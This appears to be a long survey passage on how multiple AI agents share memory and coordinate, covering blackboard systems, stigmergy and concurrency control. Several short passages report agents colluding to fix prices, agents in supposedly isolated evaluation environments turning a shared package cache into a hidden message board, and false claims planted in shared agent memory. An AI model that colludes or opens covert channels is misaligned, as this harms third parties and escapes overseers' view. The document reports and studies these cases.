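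Several researchers have tried to screen the claims themselves. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave false information to some of the agents in teams of six and compared rules for what could enter the shared store. With one of the four models tested, majority voting let in every false claim, because the agents cited evidence for their claims without revealing the evidence against them. An agent that repeats something it read in the store can also be mistaken for an independent source. Rules meant to prevent this by requiring two independent sources admitted only 5% to 13% of the true claims.

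The most successful rule accepted a claim only if it came from a source labelled authoritative and nothing contradicted it. Under this rule, a separate agent that answered questions from the store repeated the false claim in 6% to 9% of tests, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that let it answer at all. But the rule rejected more than half of the true claims, and it depends on sources being labelled honestly.

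Other systems select entries by their results. In *CoMem* (2026), each memory starts in one agent's private store and moves to the shared pool only after it has proved useful, and the system removes it if it stops helping. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a learned version, where a trained policy writes a step to the shared memory only if the step benefits later agents. This approach works well for techniques that agents use repeatedly but poorly for the spreadsheet warning, which can't build up a record of success before the one occasion when A needs it.

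An entry is much easier to trust if it includes its source. Before using a memory, a Copilot agent reads the cited lines of code in the branch it is working on. If they contradict the memory, the harness prompts the agent to store a corrected version. If they support it and the memory proves useful, the agent stores it again with a new date. This check takes only a few quick reads, but it works only for facts recorded in the code, which may not include the habits of the finance department, for example.

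Source labels also help agents avoid repeating work. One of Chroma's agents, retrying an interrupted batch, saw from the labels on a wiki page that an earlier attempt had already added most of the batch's material. But these labels are easily lost. *Always-On Agents* points out that a vector store normally has a source for each fragment but doesn't carry it over when the system condenses several fragments into one. Dates also need to survive that step and be visible to the agent reading the entry, since the large losses of accuracy that Murshed found occurred when the dates were hidden.

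Pruning can be based on age, use or replacement. Copilot deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days, and successful use may restart the 28 days. This clears out facts about abandoned code without anyone judging them, but it would also delete a warning that matters only at the end of each quarter. Replacement is more precise when it works. In Murshed's test with full names, overwriting old versions by exact name reduced the store from 995 entries to 467 and removed the mixtures of old and new that had misled readers. But with short forms of the names, the same method scattered 89% of the facts across separate entries, so old versions stayed in the store as if they were facts about somebody else.

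## Blackboards and stigmergy, from Hearsay-II to language-model agents

A fact in a shared memory store has no effect until an instance looks it up, and copy A in the shop had no reason to look for a spreadsheet that had never been mentioned to it. A blackboard addresses this problem by letting a new entry trigger the next piece of work. It is a shared workspace where contributors post partial results and react to what others have posted. *ARIADNE* (2026), which applies the idea to programming contests, distinguishes a blackboard from simple shared memory because a blackboard gradually accumulates hypotheses, constraints and partial results that all agents can build on.

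The best-known early blackboard belonged to Hearsay-II, a program that researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University developed between 1973 and 1976 to understand spoken questions.

### How Hearsay-II worked

Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980) explain that the task is difficult because speakers pause, mispronounce words and repeat themselves, and because a program's rules for interpreting sounds are incomplete. A program that made a final decision about the sounds, then the words, then the sentence would carry every early mistake through to the end. Hearsay-II instead kept rival guesses open and used later evidence to choose between them.

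The program posted these guesses, or hypotheses, on the blackboard at several levels, from short segments of sound to syllables, words and phrases. Each hypothesis had a label (such as the word "flying"), a start and end time in the recording, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. The same word hypothesis could support several competing phrases.

Separate programs called knowledge sources did the work. One turned syllables into candidate words, and another checked whether a string of words was grammatical. Each had an action and a condition that specified when it could contribute. Knowledge sources never called each other. When one changed the blackboard, a monitor found the others whose conditions involved that kind of change and queued them. A scheduler then gave every item in the queue a priority and ran the one with the highest priority.

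This separation let researchers write and test knowledge sources independently, and add or remove one without rewriting the others. They developed about 40 in three years.

### Recognizing one sentence

Erman and colleagues go through the recognition of "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", a recording 2.25 seconds long. Slightly simplified, it went as follows:

1. The first knowledge sources divided the sound into segments, grouped these into likely types of syllable and looked up words containing them. This put 90 words on the blackboard. Four of them ("are", "by", "and" and "Feldman") were correct, and 86 were wrong.
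2. Another knowledge source joined words that could be neighbours and posted four starting points: "are" at the beginning of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75).
3. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and a comparison with the sound eliminated 277 of them. The best of the rest was "Reddy", rated 85. The correct word, "any", got only 65.
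4. The scheduler left "are Reddy" for later and turned to "and Feldman". Of 100 words that could come before it, 24 survived the comparison with the sound, and "Feigenbaum" came top with 80. The scheduler preferred this to "Reddy", despite the lower rating, because "Feigenbaum" accounted for much more of the recording.
5. Several words fitted before "Feigenbaum", including "by", "about" and "cite". The phrase with "by" came out ahead, with a rating of 84 against 83 for its closest rivals.
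6. One of the words that could come before "by" was "any", which was already on the blackboard from step 3. Since "any" was also the last word of "are any", a knowledge source merged the two phrases into a complete sentence, rated 85.
7. The program discarded several dozen hypotheses that were unlikely to beat this sentence. It spent a little longer on rivals such as "are Reddy cited by", then stopped and turned the sentence into a database query.

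The correct second word was at first rated well below "Reddy". The program chose it because processing from the other end of the sentence arrived at the same word, and the blackboard let the program connect the two results. Nobody had to build that connection into a knowledge source in advance.

### Why scheduling was the hard part

In the final tests, one speaker read 23 sentences that were new to the program. Hearsay-II got 81% of them right word for word and produced the right database query for 91%. This came close to the goals that its funder, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, had set in 1971, though a 9% error rate on 23 sentences is only about two mistakes. An earlier set of knowledge sources, finished in January 1976, had got more than 90% of its sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words.

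The main obstacle was the number of actions the program could take next. Every new hypothesis could trigger several knowledge sources, whose results could trigger more. The scheduler therefore had to estimate the value of each action before running it. It based the estimate on the hypotheses that had triggered the action, a rough description of what the action would probably add, and the overall state of the blackboard.

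Erman and colleagues report an experiment that removed this choice. In each cycle, the program ran every knowledge source whose condition was met. It got 48% of sentences wrong, compared with 29% when the scheduler chose, and took more than twice as long. (Both error rates come from a different configuration than the final tests.)

A scheduler can choose well only if the ratings it relies on are reliable. The researchers at first let it choose freely at the lower levels too, but this did more harm than good. Word ratings were so unreliable that a correct word ranked, on average, between fourth and fifth among the 20 or so competing with it. The final version therefore processed sounds, syllables and single words in a fixed order and chose freely only once it had sequences of words, whose ratings were more reliable. The system also had to guess when to stop, because the first complete sentence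 it found was not necessarily the best one.

HARPY, another Carnegie-Mellon program, did better than Hearsay-II without a blackboard. It combined the same grammar and vocabulary in advance into one network of 15,000 points and searched it from left to right. On the same test data it had an error rate of 5%, against Hearsay-II's 9%, and needed about a third of the computing. Erman and colleagues attribute some of this to better tuning, but they accept that once a good procedure for a problem is known, it makes sense to run it directly. A blackboard is more useful when nobody can say in advance which steps will be needed or in what order, so a group of agents translating a thousand files one by one has little use for it.

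In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Gelernter developed Linda, a simpler relative of the blackboard for parallel programming. Programs in Linda communicate by placing tuples, which are short ordered records such as ("task", 17, "open"), in a shared tuple space. The operation `out` adds a tuple, `rd` reads one that matches a pattern, and `in` reads one and removes it. If no tuple matches, the program waits. Because `in` removes the tuple, two workers can't take the same task, though they can still duplicate work that nobody has posted as a task. Linda has no credibility ratings and leaves the programmer to decide which task matters most, which was Hearsay-II's hardest problem.

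### Termites, ants and evaporation

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment, without direct messages. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how termites build nests. Termites deposit material containing pheromone, a chemical signal that attracts further deposits, so a structure grows without a plan or a scheduler. *Stigmergic optimal transport* (2026) traces the word to the Greek for "mark" and "work" and describes the altered environment as a distributed memory.

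Foraging ants do something similar when they leave pheromone on the way home and other ants follow and strengthen the trail. In the 1990s, Marco Dorigo and colleagues turned this into ant colony optimization, a method for problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Simulated ants try out routes, favouring links with more pheromone. After each round, the program updates the pheromone τ on every link:

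τ ← (1 − ρ)τ + ΣΔτ

Here ρ is the fraction that evaporates each round, and ΣΔτ is the total the ants have just deposited on that link. Better routes get larger deposits, so they attract more ants in later rounds.

Suppose that the ants deposit 5 units per round and that ρ is 0.2. A route in constant use levels off at 25 units, because a fifth of 25 evaporates each round and the ants replace it. Then the food at the end of route A runs out, and all new deposits go to route B:

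| Rounds since the change | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 14.8 |

Route B has the stronger trail after four rounds. Without evaporation, route A would have 500 units of pheromone after 100 rounds of use, and B would need 101 rounds to overtake it, even if every ant had already switched. If ants instead chose in proportion to pheromone, about 99% would still take route A after the first round.

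Old notes in a shared workspace cause the same trouble. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) examines agents that coordinate through blockchain records, which do not fade. If a task has expired but nobody has paid the fee to update its status, it stays marked as open, and agents can waste effort on it indefinitely. The paper recommends giving each task a deadline or another way to expire. It also suggests reducing the reward for a stale task over time, which would imitate evaporation.

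Evaporation has an advantage over replacing old notes with new ones because nobody has to recognize that two notes concern the same fact. In the shop, a note calling the column `cust` would fade once agents stopped finding it useful, even if no one had linked it to the note about `customer_id`. GitHub's rule of deleting Copilot memories after 28 days without use works roughly this way. Both also remove true notes that agents seldom need, such as the warning about the finance department's spreadsheet.

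### Traces that agents leave for each other

Language-model agents can leave traces in most of the places where they work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, annotations, task queues and code repositories. An agent that commits code for another to extend is coordinating by stigmergy, even if it sends no message.

Agents sometimes coordinate this way without being asked. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game in which each was supposed to maximize its own profit. Given a private channel, they began fixing prices almost immediately. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents communicated through the public list of prices instead, and still colluded by matching each other to the penny.

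*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) recounts a less artificial case, which occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. The agents ran in evaluation environments that were supposed to be isolated, but they shared a cache of software packages. They noticed which files other agents had fetched, turned part of the cache into a message board and used it to organize.

To study this behaviour in a controlled setting, the paper uses groups of four agents. Two agents each have half of a computation, and the other two have tasks they can finish alone. The agents are told about a store, but not that it is shared or that they should collaborate. The experiment compares this shared store with a private store and with no store, across nine models from three companies.

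Agents coordinated through the shared store unprompted, and an independent replication found the same. An ant encounters a trail by walking over it, but a language-model agent normally has to use a step and some tokens to read a file, and it may see no reason to read the same file twice. Stigmergy between these agents therefore normally involves some communication overhead, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents it as having none because agents simply observe the environment. Hearsay-II's monitor solved the problem of noticing changes by activating the right program whenever something relevant changed. A harness could do the same for agents.

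### Blackboards for language models

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes one of the first blackboard systems for language models. The system answers exam-style questions. For each question, it creates expert agents in relevant subjects, which join a standing group of a planner, a critic, a decider, a cleaner and an agent that looks for contradictions. The agents have no memories of their own. In each round, a language model acting as the control unit reads the blackboard and selects agents to act. Those agents read the entire blackboard and add to it. The process ends after four rounds, or earlier if the decider finds an answer.

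Each agent ran on either Llama or Qwen, chosen at random. The system averaged 81.7% across six sets of questions, compared with 80.6% for the best fixed multi-agent system in the comparison and 80.1% for a single Qwen model reasoning step by step. These gains are small given the added complexity, and on a set of competition mathematics problems the single Qwen model scored higher than the blackboard system, 76.4% to 72.8%.

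The mixture of models explains part of that loss. The blackboard scored 78.6% on the same problems when every agent ran on Qwen, beating the single model. When every agent ran on Llama, it scored 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for Llama alone. A blackboard shared by copies of one model can therefore help or hurt, depending on the model.

Han and Zhang also removed the control unit and let every agent decide for itself whether to respond. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point on the three sets of questions they tested, but the system used about 3 to 4.5 times as many tokens. Scheduling had made Hearsay-II both faster and more accurate, whereas here it mainly reduced token use. Language models may be able to judge reasonably well when they have something to add, but an agent has to use tokens reading the blackboard before it can decide to stay silent.

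The cleaner agent serves the same purpose as pheromone evaporation, but instead of working at a fixed rate, it deletes messages it judges redundant or useless. When it only marked these messages and left them on the blackboard, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points on all three sets.

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tested a blackboard on a problem closer to office work. The system had to answer questions from large collections of data files without being told which files were relevant. It divided each collection among several helper agents, which analysed their files in advance. A main agent then posted requests for the data it needed on the blackboard, and any helper that judged it could contribute replied. In one example, three of eight helpers responded and together covered all the necessary files.

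The comparison included a system that put all the files into one prompt, a search that retrieved the five most relevant files, and an orchestrator that assigned requests to helpers by name. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over three sets of tasks.

| Model | All files in prompt | Search | Orchestrator | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 1.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
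| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.7 | 18.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 4.1 | 23.0 | 27.6 | 31.4 |

The blackboard scored highest with every model. One of its largest gains was on astronomy questions, where the collection had 1,556 files. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 18.0% on these questions, compared with 8.5% for the orchestrator. Salemi and colleagues attribute such results to self-selection, since a helper that has studied its files can better judge their relevance than an orchestrator that hasn't.

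That explanation is plausible, but the blackboard also used more resources. On a sample of 50 questions, it cost 1.8 times as much as the orchestrator because many helpers processed each request, though it took about the same time. An orchestrator that sent every request to every helper might have closed some of the performance gap. The system also lacks a central feature of Hearsay-II, because helpers can't build on each other's partial results. They read requests on a shared board but reply on a second one that only the main agent can read, which keeps them from influencing each other.

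### Whether the messages need a fixed format

Kim and colleagues set blackboards aside, arguing that classical blackboard systems assume structured messages rather than natural language, which limits their direct use with language-model agents. This objection is based on the design of those systems rather than on test results, since none of the five ways of organizing agents in the paper's large comparison was a blackboard.

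It accurately describes Hearsay-II. A knowledge source could respond to a new word only because the word appeared at a known level, with a label, times and a rating in expected places. A remark in ordinary English would have triggered nothing, but language models don't have this limitation. Han and Zhang's agents wrote ordinary messages, and the control unit read them and chose which agent should act next. Salemi and colleagues' helpers responded to requests in plain language. Both systems performed at least as well on average as the alternatives in their tests, so a blackboard for language models can work without a fixed format.

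It may still work better with one. *PatchBoard* (2026) compares three designs on the simulated household chores of ALFWorld: a plain blackboard, a blackboard with structured entries, and PatchBoard itself, which also checks every change against rules about who may write what and in which form. PatchBoard solved the most tasks. The plain blackboard used far more tokens per solved task. Structured entries removed much of that excess, but the success rate stayed below PatchBoard's. Without the checked format for changes, PatchBoard used more than twice as many tokens per solved task.

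*Towards Faithful Sentimental Image Captioning via Evidence-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes SEA-Cap, an image-captioning system that takes the same approach. Each agent reads only the fields it needs and writes back typed entries, which software can check. The paper justifies this design by arguing that free-form conversation spreads errors and that a fixed format lets designers replace one model with another without changing the rest of the system.

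So the objection seems mistaken. Classical blackboards needed structure because their programs couldn't read prose. Language models can read prose, but structure limits how much of it they have to read. In another of PatchBoard's tests, giving every agent the whole board instead of a limited view lowered the success rate about as much as removing the checked format did, which supports this interpretation. Han and Zhang's agents could read everything because a few rounds of discussion of one exam question fit easily into a context window, but a thousand agents working for a day would produce far too much text to fit.

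However, a fixed format doesn't supply the ratings that Hearsay-II's scheduler depended on. A field marked "confidence: 85" is easy to add, but one agent's 85 may not mean the same as another's. Hearsay-II had this problem even with programs its own researchers had written and tuned.

### Forty-five agents and a forum

Anthropic tried a much looser arrangement, in which it gave 45 agents identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all could post on a shared forum. No scheduler assigned the work. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared this group with its usual method, in which independent agents each search an assigned part of the code.

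With the model Mythos Preview, the forum group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. A forum group running Opus 4.8 found 41, so the result depended heavily on the model.

The total number of flaws found overstates the advantage of the Mythos Preview forum group. The group found almost 13 times as many as the independent agents, but it also used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of its finds were outside each project's core directories, where the independent agents had been directed to look. Within the core directories, the group found about five flaws per million tokens, compared with about three for the independent agents. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure.

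The forum group found 266 flaws, the independent agents found 21, and 12 turned up in both searches. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the independent agents found only nine flaws that the forum group missed, while the forum group found 254 that the independent agents missed.

The forum group did have advantages. Its agents could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, built their own tools, and specialized in particular kinds of vulnerability. They were still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate late in the run. Anthropic expects such specialization to beat uncoordinated search in future. But the forum agents had two abilities the other group lacked, since they could communicate and choose where to look. A third group that could choose where to look but had no forum would have shown how much the communication contributed.

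A forum may not be enough to make identical agents divide up the work. In another experiment, Anthropic told a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which produces realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have compared notes.

Searching for flaws is also unusually tolerant of individual mistakes. If one agent misses a bug, the others can carry on because none of them builds on its work. The groups in Anthropic's game-building experiment also had a forum, but their agents had to change the same program, and those running the older models still got in each other's way.

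## What happens when many instances write at once

Agents that change the same thing at the same time can spoil each other's work even when each does its own job well. Database engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s as concurrency control. Their vocabulary applies to agents, but their remedies work less well because a database transaction, a group of reads and writes treated as one unit, usually lasts milliseconds, whereas an agent may spend minutes thinking between reading something and acting on it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures usually blamed on poor communication between agents come from this gap.

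### Stale reads and lost updates

Suppose the shop keeps a wiki page about the nightly report, and copies A and B both open it at 10:00. At 10:03, A adds the column's new name, `customer_id`, and saves the page. At 10:05, B adds the warning about the finance department's spreadsheet to the version it opened at 10:00, and saves that. B's version replaces A's and the new column name disappears, which is called a lost update. Neither agent gets an error message, because each only saved a page.

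If the wiki had saved only the changed lines, both additions would have survived. But B would still have the old column name, `cust`, in its context and would use it in any code it wrote next. Acting on information that another agent has since changed is called a stale read.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a real lost update. Two Claude Code instances each wrote a script to change a database's structure, and each numbered its script 267. The scripts had different contents but the same filename, so the second overwrote the first.

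How often agents write from stale information depends on the work. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) tested 100 unprotected sessions of each of three kinds of job. Agents wrote from stale information in every session of editing and review, in 33% of sessions that sorted incoming items, and in none where they made a plan and then executed it.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 small programming tasks. Teams that chose their own tasks had a median of 19 test failures, compared with 4 for teams whose tasks were assigned in advance. Agents in the self-organizing teams silently overwrote each other's files, but they also started tasks before their prerequisites, so overwriting explains only part of the difference.

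Giving each agent its own files prevents lost updates but not stale reads. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two agents working on a live computer cluster. Agent A had to repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to make a test copy of one of those services, running the same version as the original. B looked up the version before A repaired the service, and A listed the services before B's copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the test copy was running the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have run the correct version.

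Database engineers call a result serializable if the same agents could have produced it by working one after another. This result was not serializable, even though no two agents wrote to the same object.

### Locks and the 1/s limit

A lock is a marker that lets only one agent change something until the lock is released. If B had needed a lock to open the wiki page, it would have waited for A to finish and then read the new column name.

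Agents that share a lock have to wait for one another. Suppose a task takes one agent time T when it works alone, and the agent holds the lock for a fraction s of that time. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the group can finish at most 1/(sT) tasks per unit of time, compared with 1/T for a single agent. The group can therefore never do the work of more than 1/s agents, however many it has. If agents hold the lock for a tenth of each task, the limit is the work of ten agents.

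Cursor ran into this limit in an early version of its programming system. Agents of equal rank used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim tasks and record their progress, and a lock protected the file. Lin first reported that 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three, and later said one to three. The agents spent most of their time waiting. If the lock was the only bottleneck, a throughput of two to three means that each agent held it for between a third and a half of each task. For all 20 to stay busy, each could have held it for at most 5% of a task, or 15 seconds if the task took five minutes.

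The agents also misused the lock in several ways:

- They held it for too long or forgot to release it.
- They failed while holding it, which left everyone else waiting.
- They tried to take a lock they already held, or to lock and unlock when this wasn't allowed.
- They changed the file without taking the lock at all.

More prompting didn't help. Cursor also gave the agents a tool for waiting on another agent's work, but they rarely used it.

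A harness can take some of these decisions away from the agents, for instance by refusing any write without a lock and releasing each lock after a time limit. In *Token Coherence*, Parakhin (2026) used a default limit of 30 seconds and found that it sometimes expired while an agent was still writing, which caused the system to discard good work. This happened on overloaded machines, where the model could take more than 20 seconds to respond.

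Better enforcement doesn't prevent deadlock, in which two agents each hold a lock that the other needs. Lyu and colleagues tested locking with only two agents at a time, on ten workloads built to cause conflicts, and still saw 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Agents tend to read widely before they start, so each one locked much of the shared data against changes and then found that the other had done the same. Locking smaller units, such as single functions instead of whole files, lets more agents work at once but gives the software more locks to track.

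Locks prevent stale reads when the software applies them properly. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, they eliminated stale reads in all three kinds of job but slowed the sessions. In a separate synthetic test, the system dropped 40.7% of operations.

### Optimistic concurrency control

Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without locks and rejects a write if the data has changed since the agent read it. In the shop, the wiki could give each saved version a number. If A and B both open version 7 and A saves version 8 first, the wiki rejects B's change because it was based on version 7. B then has to read the page again and redo its edit.

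This suits databases because conflicts are rare and a retry takes milliseconds. For agents, conflicts are more likely and a retry may mean repeating minutes of paid reasoning. If other agents change the relevant data at an average rate λ, and a time t passes between reading and writing, the chance of no conflict is

P = e^(−λt)

Suppose 19 other agents each change the same page once every ten minutes, or 1.9 changes a minute in total. The page would change an average of 9.5 times during a five-minute task, and the chance of no changes is e^(−9.5), or about 1 in 13,000. At the same rate, a database transaction lasting ten milliseconds would finish before any change more than 99.9% of the time.

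The model assumes that changes arrive independently and at a constant rate, that they all affect the same page, and that any change forces a retry. It also assumes that the other agents' writes succeed. If all 20 agents started together on the same page and each needed exactly five minutes, one would succeed in every round and 19 would start again, so the group would use 20 agents to produce the work of one.

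Real work is usually less concentrated. If the 19 agents spread the same number of changes evenly over 100 pages, an agent that reads one page has a 91% chance of avoiding a conflict, but the chance falls to 15% if it reads 20. Reading widely, which causes deadlocks, therefore also makes optimistic control fail more often.

In Lyu and colleagues' tests, optimistic control caused 0.95 restarts per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one after another. The table shows how long each method took on the task with the test copy, and its average speed across the ten workloads relative to running one agent at a time.

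| Method | Time for the test-copy task | Correct result | Average speed on ten workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after another | 50.2 s | Yes | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04 |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93 |
| Notification and repair | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4 |

Locks and optimistic concurrency control removed almost all the benefit of adding a second agent, but without coordination only 13% of trials ended correctly. These workloads were unusually prone to conflict, so the results don't show how the methods would perform for a typical group of agents.

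Optimistic control can still work for agents when little time passes between reading and writing. Cursor replaced the lock on its shared file with this method and found it simpler and more robust. But the agents were still confused and still avoided hard tasks in favour of small, safe changes. Cursor later switched to using planner and worker agents, and now accepts that agents will sometimes briefly collide over a file.

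### Notification and repair

Restarting is wasteful because most of an interrupted agent's work may still be good. When B learned that A had repaired the original service, it needed to change only one setting on the test copy.

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, uses this fact. At the start, it gives each agent a rank, and the final result should match what the agents would have produced by working in that order. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the harness adds a message to the later agent's context. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. On the test-copy task, the repair took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds for a restart under optimistic control.

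The messages travel in only one direction. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y while another sets y to half of x. If each responded to the other's changes, they would keep halving forever. With a fixed order, the later agent updates its number once and stops.

The harness may also have to undo writes that arrived in the wrong order, so every tool that changes something needs a way to reverse the change. The harness can't reverse an email or a payment, so an agent must wait to send one until all earlier-ranked agents have finished.

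CoAgent used about 15% more tokens than running the agents one after another, and 5 of its 100 trials failed because an agent wrongly decided that a change didn't matter. The agents ran on DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model, and stronger models might make this mistake less often. The tests involved only two agents at a time. In a group of hundreds, the notifications could take up much of each agent's context.

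### Chroma's Fission protocol

Chroma took a different approach for Foundation, its wiki for groups of agents. Its protocol, Fission, uses locks but never undoes the work of an agent it interrupts. As Escriva describes it, the protocol works like this:

1. Foundation divides incoming material into batches, and each batch keeps the time at which it arrived.
2. The agent handling a batch searches the wiki without locking anything. When it first reads a page, it takes an exclusive lock, which keeps other agents from reading or changing that page.
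3. If another agent already holds the lock, the older batch has priority. An agent with a newer batch waits, while an agent with an older batch interrupts the holder and takes the page.
4. The interrupted agent releases its locks immediately, but any pages it has already saved stay as they are.
5. It then starts its batch again with the original arrival time, and works out from the wiki how much it has already done.

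Agents wait only for older batches, so they can't wait for each other in a circle. Because an interrupted batch keeps its arrival time, it eventually becomes the oldest, and then nothing can interrupt it.

An ordinary database would undo the saved pages in step 4, so that other users never saw half of a transaction. Fission guarantees this only for single pages, not for the wiki as a whole. Escriva argues that a fact an agent has correctly added to a page is just as useful if the agent is interrupted afterwards. This is reasonable for a wiki of mostly separate facts, but it would be dangerous in the shop if an agent were interrupted after renaming the database column and before changing the code that uses it.

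Fission also depends on agents making changes in a safe order, for example by writing a section before adding links to it. Chroma found that a to-do list helped with this, and that Haiku 4.5, a small model, could resume interrupted work with the help of a search agent.

When an agent was interrupted while waiting to read, its next attempt returned to the page that had caused the interruption about 39.7% of the time. When an agent was interrupted while waiting to write, 28.2% of the changes made on its next attempt shared a beginning or an ending with that page. Escriva takes these figures as evidence that a fair number of agents needed the contested pages. Many interruptions also seem to have concerned pages the agent could do without.

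Neither figure measures how much reasoning Fission saves. Escriva calls the share of paid reasoning that survives "goodput" and presents it as the aim of the design, but doesn't report it or compare Fission's speed and cost with another method's. Chroma sells Foundation, so an outside test would be especially useful. The 1/s limit also applies to Fission's locks on any page that every batch has to read, such as the wiki's home page.

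Chroma had tried two alternatives. Letting several agents read a page at once led to more interruptions. An earlier version that combined changes with Git, a version control system, led agents to give up on edits. In seven of the eight cases Escriva lists, the agent abandoned its edit because of conflicts or stale reads. In the other, the agent correctly concluded that its edit was unnecessary.

### Caches, clocks and mergeable data

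Multicore processors have a similar problem, because each core keeps its own copies of data from shared memory. When one core changes a value, a cache coherence protocol marks the other cores' copies as invalid, and each of those cores fetches the new value only when it needs the data. Parakhin applies this to documents that agents share. Sending an 8,192-token plan to five agents at each of 50 steps takes about 2 million tokens, even if the plan rarely changes.

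For n agents working for S steps, with a document that changes in a share V of those steps, Parakhin derives a minimum saving of

1 − n/S − V

With four agents, 40 steps and documents that change in 5% of steps, the formula gives a saving of 85%. In simulations, the saving was 95% at that rate of change and 84% when documents changed in half of all steps. The simulated savings were higher than the formula's because an agent that misses several changes in a row needs to fetch only the latest version.

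These savings are measured against a baseline that resends every document to every agent at every step, which a well-designed harness wouldn't do. The simulations also used no language models. A real agent may ignore the invalidation because the outdated text remains in its context, whereas a processor core cannot use a value marked invalid.

Vector clocks can reveal that two agents worked without seeing each other's changes, though they don't save tokens. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes how they work. Each agent keeps a list of counts, one for every agent. It adds one to its own count whenever it does something, and it sends the list with every message. When it receives a message, it also raises any of its other counts that are lower than the sender's to match.

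Suppose A's edit to a page has the counts (A: 3, B: 1) and B's has (A: 2, B: 2). Each edit has one count higher than the other's, so neither agent had received the other's latest edit. If B's counts had been (A: 3, B: 2), B would have received A's edit before making its own, though B's model might still have overlooked it.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) uses these lists to check, as agents run, which earlier events each could know about. In *Caucus V1*, Meiklejohn (2026) passes a much simpler version between an agent that writes code and one that reviews it. From a count of two for the writer and one for the reviewer, the writer can tell that it is revising earlier work. Because the two agents take turns, the counts track their progress but don't detect simultaneous changes, which the system can't yet handle.

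Mergeable data types, usually called CRDTs, avoid rejected writes. They combine changes by rules that give every copy the same result, whatever order the changes arrive in. A list that only grows is a simple example, because two additions can both be kept. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) used such a type to let up to five agents write one program together. In 600 trials, working in parallel ranged from 21.1% faster to 39.4% slower than working in sequence, depending on the task. Part of the slowdown came from the parallel agents writing much more code.

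The software never failed to merge the agents' text, but the merged text didn't always make sense as a program, for example because two agents had each defined the same thing. Pugachev estimates that 5% to 10% of runs had such conflicts, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures are hard to reconcile.

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) tested how much merging alone contributes. Two agents built an accounting program, and a model scored the result from 0 to 1. Pairs that worked in separate folders and had their files combined afterwards averaged 0.456, while a single agent given the same amount of time averaged 0.544. Pairs with a shared, mergeable workspace averaged 0.575, and those that could also claim files and message each other averaged 0.669. The difference between 0.456 and 0.669 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences could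 be. Quality declined with more than two agents.

Merging therefore seems most useful for notes and lists, where agents mostly add entries. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes an optimistic control system for agents, recommends mergeable types for these additions and reserves its own method for changes that no rule can safely combine.

### What the CAP theorem does and does not imply

A consistency model specifies which versions of the data a read may return. Under strong consistency, every read reflects the latest write. Under bounded staleness, which Parakhin's system uses, a read may be out of date by no more than a set amount. Under eventual consistency, copies agree once changes stop arriving, but until then they may be out of date by any amount.

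The CAP theorem concerns data stored in several places. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved that when a network failure cuts some of these places off from others, a system can't guarantee both consistency and availability. Consistency means every read returns the latest write or an error, and availability means every request gets an answer other than an error.

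Suppose the shop keeps copies of its wiki in two cities and the connection between them fails. However good its models are, the shop must either stop accepting some requests until the connection returns or let agents in both cities continue and risk split-brain, in which two parts of a group decide the same question differently without knowing it.

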